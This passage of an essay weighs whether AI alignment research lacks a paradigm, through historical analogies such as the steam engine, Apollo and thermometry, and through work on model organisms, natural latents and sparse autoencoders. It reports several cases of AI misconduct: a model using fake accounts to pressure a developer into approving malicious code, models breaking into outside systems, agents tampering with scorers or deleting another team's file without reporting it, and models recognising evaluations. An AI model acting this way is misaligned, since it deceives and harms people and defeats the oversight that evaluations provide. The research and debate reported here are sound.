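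Hubinger largely accepts that current models don't show the hardest problems, but still thinks experiments can help. Researchers can build "model organisms", models with a deliberately created flaw, and check whether a method finds or removes it. Such work has already taught them about inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable there. The model may still learn to cheat, but is less likely to behave badly in general. Few people would have guessed this from theory, and it gave researchers a new idea about how one bad behavior spreads to others.

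Some researchers, such as Adrià Garriga-Alonso, are more optimistic still. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that he quit an AI safety job because further speculative alignment work seemed pointless. He replied to Hubinger that developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake. An aligned model could also help people monitor a slightly smarter successor. Hubinger answered that a misaligned model could sabotage the safety research on its successor long before any model could take over the world directly, and that the gap between one model and the next may keep growing.

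### What the tests measure

Events in 2026 made the good scores harder to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized that they were being evaluated.

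This does not contradict the near-zero rate of agentic misalignment, which covered a different kind of behavior. It illustrates Wentworth's point about knowing what to look for, since a low score is reassuring only about the behavior that someone thought to test. It also illustrates the loop working, because people noticed the failure and investigated it.

It is not even settled which failures count as misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that Anthropic told Congress these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned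 goals, and that it later backed away from this claim.

Independent tests avoid one weakness of a company's own scores, since developers can't easily train on questions they haven't seen. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) keeps its test items private and reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker runs the models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scorer or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

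GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences count against Wentworth's claim that ordinary business incentives will fix visible problems without alignment researchers. The companies have similar customers, but some have removed far more of the cheating than others. Differences in the models' size or ability may explain part of the gap, so these results don't prove that alignment research reduced the cheating.

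Estimates of how often models cheat also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at offensive cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. Two earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, but the audits covered different models and counted different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Strict warnings reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. They also shifted the remaining cheating from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure, so a test that looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

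Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to reach an overall judgment from such evidence. It argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. It acknowledges, among other limits, that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The report rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

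Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks. According to Mowshowitz, they questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, it is an example of people agreeing on the size of a risk but not on how to establish it.

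### Measurement without agreed concepts

Empirical researchers now use similar audits and model organisms, study many of the same kinds of misbehavior, and can often reproduce and reduce them. This is well beyond the nearly random fact-gathering that Kuhn described. Their experiments on inoculation prompting and test awareness have also given them new ways to ask why a model behaves well, so the premise that experiments on current models can't supply new frames is too strong.

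Experiments on current models do not yet share a standard of success. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have not settled on a way to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests. Cotra thinks the field lacks even a shared understanding of the current risk, and she wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, test them in many ways and publish the evidence.

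A dispute in the comments on Evan Hubinger's essay shows how wide the disagreement is. Hubinger suggested that Claude 3 Opus might compare well with a typical person in its extrapolated volition, which is roughly what it would want if it knew more and could reflect for longer. A commenter replied that the model had come no more than a millionth of the way. They were discussing the same model but had different extrapolation procedures in mind. Hubinger thought it might count in Claude's favor that it would defer to a reasonable extrapolation of what humans want. Another reader objected that, by this standard, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better. More audits of Claude wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what the audits should measure.

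So the experiments are the shared practice of one school, not yet a paradigm for the field. To pass Kwa's test, that school would have to solve a problem that the other schools already consider important. Eliminating blackmail in test scenarios doesn't qualify, since even Hubinger considers it one of the easy cases.

Model organisms offer a more promising route. One team could build models that hide their misalignment well, and another could try to find and remove it without knowing how the first team put it there. Skeptics could help design the models, and everyone could agree beforehand on what counts as success. Wentworth could still object that deliberate flaws may not resemble those that arise naturally, and Hubinger accepts that researchers would have to generalize from one to the other. But skeptics could partly address that objection by choosing flaws they expect to arise naturally.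 Many teams could run such tests at the same time.

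## The examples each side cites

Theory-minded alignment researchers cite fields where somebody found the right concepts first, while empirical researchers cite technologies that people built before they could explain them. Most of these historical cases are more mixed than either side suggests.

### Insight before practice

Soares thinks it would be hard to get something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, unless a researcher retreated to a "mountain lair" for several years to rethink the concepts. Einstein did take years to get from realizing in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity to finding the final equations in November 1915. But he had help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the geometry he needed, and in 1913 they published a version of the theory that was wrong. He could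 also check the theory against Mercury's orbit, which rotates by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. The 1913 version accounted for only 18 of these, and the 1915 version for all 43.

Grothendieck fits the image of the lair even less well. In the 1960s he led a large seminar near Paris whose members developed his ideas together, and Jean Dieudonné helped him write up the foundations. One of their main goals was to prove the Weil conjectures, which André Weil had stated in 1949 and which concern the number of solutions to certain equations. Pierre Deligne, one of Grothendieck's students, finished the proof in 1974. (Grothendieck did eventually withdraw to a village in the Pyrenees, but only in 1991.)

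These cases support the weak version of the argument against adding people. A hundred more physicists probably wouldn't have produced general relativity in 1908, but Grothendieck's concepts gave a whole group something to work on. Einstein and Grothendieck also worked on problems that others already considered important, which Kwa thinks the founders of a paradigm must do.

Adam Scholl, another forum member, thinks that most work that founded a paradigm used evidence, but often in ways that conventional scientists would not have recognized. He finds it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon saying that they depended on "immediate feedback loops" with the systems of their day. This seems right about Darwin, who gathered evidence for about twenty years before publishing. Carnot is a less convincing example, because he developed his theory in 1824 by asking what limits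 the efficiency of steam engines, which people had been using for more than a century.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth argues that normal engineering works because it rests on solid theory. Mechanical engineers have Newton's mechanics, electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations, and chemical engineers have the periodic table. They can test parts separately, predict how the parts will behave together, and often build a new kind of bridge or circuit correctly on the first try. He treats software as an exception and expects AI to be like software but worse. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he adds that brute-force iteration usually works badly unless theory has already narrowed the search.

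He imagines engineers in 1600 who want to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible, and says they would do better to study materials and structures than to build ever-taller towers. This is probably good advice, since nobody has built a mile-high tower even now. But medieval masons gave Lincoln Cathedral a spire that may have reached 160 meters, without any modern theory of structures. The theory also needed experiments. In 1638 Galileo correctly worked out how a beam's strength depends on its width and depth, but his formula overestimated that strength by a factor of about three. Edme Mariotte found the error decades later by testing beams until they broke.

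Wentworth is less opposed to experiments than this may suggest. If he had wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, he would have made prototypes quickly, measured everything he could, and looked for models that unified the strange results. Bell Labs did something similar. William Shockley's design for a field-effect transistor failed in 1945, and John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. Experiments on this effect led to a different kind of transistor in 1947. The team relied on quantum theory but needed the failed device to find out what they had left out.

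Yudkowsky and Soares make the harshest comparison, to alchemy. Chapter 11 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", and the book's website explains the comparison in *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*. If many alchemists in 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked. Doctors who believed in the four humors would have done no better at treating rabies with medicinal plants. On this view, having several alignment plans is not reassuring if the whole field is immature.

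Alchemists did make discoveries, such as phosphorus, which Hennig Brand found in 1669 while looking for the philosopher's stone in urine. An essay in Nautilus says alchemy led to science, but that took centuries, and alignment has a deadline. A better objection to the comparison is that alchemists failed because no chemical reaction turns one element into another, and nobody has shown that alignment is beyond current methods in the same way. The rabies example is also awkward, because Louis Pasteur began treating bitten patients in 1885, using dried spinal cords from infected rabbits, before anyone knew what a virus was. He had the germ theory of disease, which put him far ahead of the humoral doctors, but he didn't need a mature science of viruses.

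The website's account of OceanGate is more relevant to current alignment work. The company took tourists to the Titanic wreck in a carbon-fiber submersible and monitored the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that warning signs don't help people who can't interpret them. But OceanGate had already fired David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, after he warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring wasn't enough. Better theory might have helped, but listening to Lochridge would have helped too.

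### Practice before theory

The steam engine is the classic example of a technology that came before its theory. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen built a more practical engine in 1712. Physicists didn't work out thermodynamics until around 1850. Chris Olah, the interpretability researcher, put the steam engine near the easy end of a scale of how hard alignment might be, with the Apollo program in the middle. Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, alignment is at most as hard as building the steam engine, and they can solve it.

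Newcomen did benefit from earlier science. His engine relied on air pressure to push a piston into a partial vacuum, and experimenters had studied both since the 1640s. Theory also revealed something that a century of tinkering had not, a limit on how much heat any engine can turn into work. In modern terms:

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot)

With a boiler at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 20°C (293 K), a steam engine can turn at most about 21% of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines converted roughly 1%. Engineers could improve their engines without knowing the limit, but they couldn't tell how much improvement was possible.

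A critic of Hubinger's optimism imagines an engineer in 1765 who has to build the first steam-powered vehicle and will die if anything is wrong with it. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a real one without brakes in 1769 and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Decades of experience with steam pumps had not exposed the problem, because pumps don't need brakes. Researchers who work only with today's models could miss a danger in the same way.

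A forum commenter, probably Thomas Kwa, thinks alignment researchers should pay more attention to complex engineering projects such as Apollo. In the comments on Shimi's *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation* (2024), the commenter gives five reasons why the preparadigmatic frame is overrated:

1. Not everyone accepts Kuhn's ideas, and they lack clear empirical support beyond his own case studies.
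2. Words like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstandings on the forum.
3. AI safety researchers want to produce a particular artifact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. They agree about ends much more than scientists in Kuhn's examples did, and are mostly confused about means.
4. Physicists can often find a concept, such as temperature, that makes the laws simple. Theories of AI agents will probably look more like biology, so more of the work will come after researchers understand the outline and can communicate.
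5. Until recently there were no artificial agents to study, so researchers lacked the tools to develop testable theories of agency and alignment.

The third reason is the most doubtful, because the people arguing about Claude 3 Opus agreed little on what good values would be. The fifth explains why the field might have lacked a paradigm in the past and gives some reason to expect faster progress now.

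Apollo partly supports Wentworth. NASA could divide the work among about 400,000 people because engineers already knew how to use Newton's mechanics to calculate a route to the Moon. Wentworth quotes a fictional dialogue about engineers without that theory, one of whom proposes to aim a spaceplane at the Moon and let the pilot adjust. But NASA also had to solve some problems without an adequate theory. The rocket's F-1 engines suffered from unstable combustion, which nobody could predict reliably. Engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests, in many of which they set off small bombs inside a running engine to see whether the combustion would stabilize, and they changed the design until it did. This trial and error worked, but it depended on being able to cause the failure safely on a test stand.

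Deep learning is the example closest to alignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 essay that basically all progress in deep learning had been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected alignment to progress the same way. He thought there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and he wanted to recruit the best of that larger group to work on alignment. He still saw a role for conceptual work, and his favorite kind of research starts by thinking about which methods could still work on superhuman models, then tests them on current ones.

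The history mostly supports him. For example, in 2015 two Google researchers introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. It became a standard technique, although Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2018 that the inventors' explanation of why it worked was probably wrong. Researchers could still see that it worked because they had a score to improve, such as the share of images a network labels correctly. Alignment has no such agreed score. Wentworth draws a different lesson from deep learning. He thinks early AI researchers failed because they chose a program's concepts by hand, while later ones let training find better concepts, in a form that people can't read. Those concepts were good enough to make AI more capable, but alignment researchers may need to read them.

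One critic suspects that the physicists Wentworth hopes to recruit succeed because experiments expose their mistakes, and cites string theory as a warning of what happens when experiments can't. Its mathematics is beautiful, but physicists still argue about whether to keep funding it. Probing strings directly might take about 10¹⁵ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Agent foundations researchers are better off, because they can train a network and look inside. But string theorists have long shared concepts, methods and problems, which suggests that a shared framework isn't enough for a field to advance.

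### The measurement of temperature

Wentworth observes that sciences have often advanced quickly once people had tools to measure what they studied. *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang that Shimi recommends, describes how hard it was to get such a tool. NYU lecture slides on the book quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each thermometer maker kept his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. But *On Inventing Temperature and the Realness of Properties* points out that to check a thermometer, they needed either another thermometer they could trust or a good theory of temperature, which was hard to develop without thermometers.

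The people who developed thermometers started before the foundations were settled and fixed them later. Experimenters found that the temperature of boiling water, which had seemed an obvious fixed point, varied with the vessel and how hard the water boiled. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended measuring the steam instead. Josiah Wedgwood, the potter, extended the scale to furnaces that would have destroyed a mercury thermometer. He measured how much standard pieces of clay shrank in the heat, then matched his scale to the ordinary one over a range where both methods worked. In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming any theory of heat, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, but air thermometers agreed much more closely.

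The theory that the steam engine had helped produce then led to better thermometers. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used Carnot's idealized heat engine to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. Thomson and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how real gases depart from the ideal, and used the results to correct gas thermometers.

This history only partly supports each side. Experimenters made real progress without a settled concept of temperature, but they needed theory to know what they were measuring. More than 150 years passed between Halley's complaint and Thomson's definition, and many of the steps depended on earlier ones, much as in Soares's model of serial work. But the early work survived later changes in theory. Norsen (2010) argues that "temperature" kept its meaning through two radical changes in the surrounding physics. If alignment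 is similar, researchers could begin measuring something before they fully understand it.

Alignment may not be so similar. Shimi warns that classical physics has regularities that most human endeavors lack. Water boils the same way every year, while AI models change every few months. Wedgwood could also compare his clay with a trusted instrument over some range. To extend a test to superhuman models in the same way, researchers would need models that already show the worrying behavior and that people can still check.

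### Natural latents and sparse autoencoders

Both sides can cite some of alignment's own results. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call natural latents a "major foothold" on the problem of which concepts different minds will share. If people and AIs share concepts, researchers might be able to find a human concept inside an AI and aim the AI at it.

Their standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their motion. If the error grew tenfold with each collision, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after about nineteen collisions. Soon an observer can predict the gas only from a few quantities that don't change, such as its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true of a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to use energy as a concept.

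A natural latent generalizes this. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of a system, such as the gas at two distant times, and let Λ be a summary. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Redundancy:** an observer can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.
- **Mediation:** once an observer knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.

These conditions guarantee that Λ contains everything the two parts have in common. Suppose an observer can work out some other quantity from either part alone. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the value worked out from *X*₁ must be independent of the value worked out from *X*₂. But they are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is fixed, so Λ must determine it.

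This is a real theorem, but it covers only part of the problem. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents might let them identify which variables belong in a law, such as the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature, but not the law itself. They also don't know how a neural network represents such variables. In 2025 they moved on to looking for the next result to build on.

A critic in the comments on the 2025 update says the research went straight from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction, the mistake for which Francis Bacon criticized the followers of Aristotle. The critic thinks this lumps together an object, such as a particular tree, and a category, such as "tree", which the study of language separates at the start. The same critic admits to not having followed the research closely since mid-2024, and ranks Wentworth's broader alignment philosophy very highly.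 Another commenter says that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy. The gas example is also less reassuring than it looks. Another forum member points out that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of temperature, pressure or entropy, so a concept can be natural in Wentworth's sense and still take people thousands of years to find.

Sparse autoencoders come from the empirical side. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. In a common version, the training minimizes:

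‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

Here *x* is the model's activity, *x̂* is the reconstruction, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

Wentworth objects to this general approach because researchers who decide in advance that concepts are neurons, or directions in the model's activity, are choosing units that are easy to measure but may not be the ones the model uses. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he dismissed most current research. Alexander Oldenziel disagreed, even though he had helped organize ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised. Oldenziel called sparse autoencoders exciting and blanket dismissals silly, and thought theory would eventually produce results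 by engaging with "mundane, prosaic things". One commenter accepted that empirical work was valuable but thought an additional researcher would do more good working on theory, which had far fewer people.

Results in 2025 gave both sides some support. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. For one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features matched between runs. Regnault would have considered this a bad sign. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar settings, and made further work on them a lower priority. But that same month, Anthropic described an audit in which four teams searched for a hidden objective that its researchers had trained into a model. Three teams found it,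 using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

Sparse autoencoders can help people find things they weren't looking for, even though their features may not be the model's real units. Natural latents come with a guarantee but have yet to help anyone audit a model. By 2025 neither line of work had solved the other's problem, though the two could still meet. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth thought that interpretability researchers were approaching the problem of abstraction from the empirical side, and he considered such convergence typical of an emerging paradigm.

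### How far the cases can go

People choose historical examples after they know the outcome. Soares can cite general relativity and Aschenbrenner can cite deep learning, but nobody in this debate has drawn a random sample of fields and counted how often theory came first. Kuhn's examples have the same problem. A commenter quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) says that Kuhn kept reusing a handful of atypical examples, and that molecular biology works too differently from fundamental physics for one theory of science to cover both.

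The examples also come from fields where people could try again after a failure. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, and their builders learned from the wrecks. Apollo's lunar ascent engine came closer to needing to work the first time, because it had no backup and nobody had ever fired one on the Moon. But NASA had tested the design on the ground, in Earth orbit and in lunar orbit. If the engine had failed on the surface, two astronauts would have died, but engineers on Earth could have investigated the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt after a failure with superintelligence, and none of these examples shows whether theory or trial and error can succeed without one.
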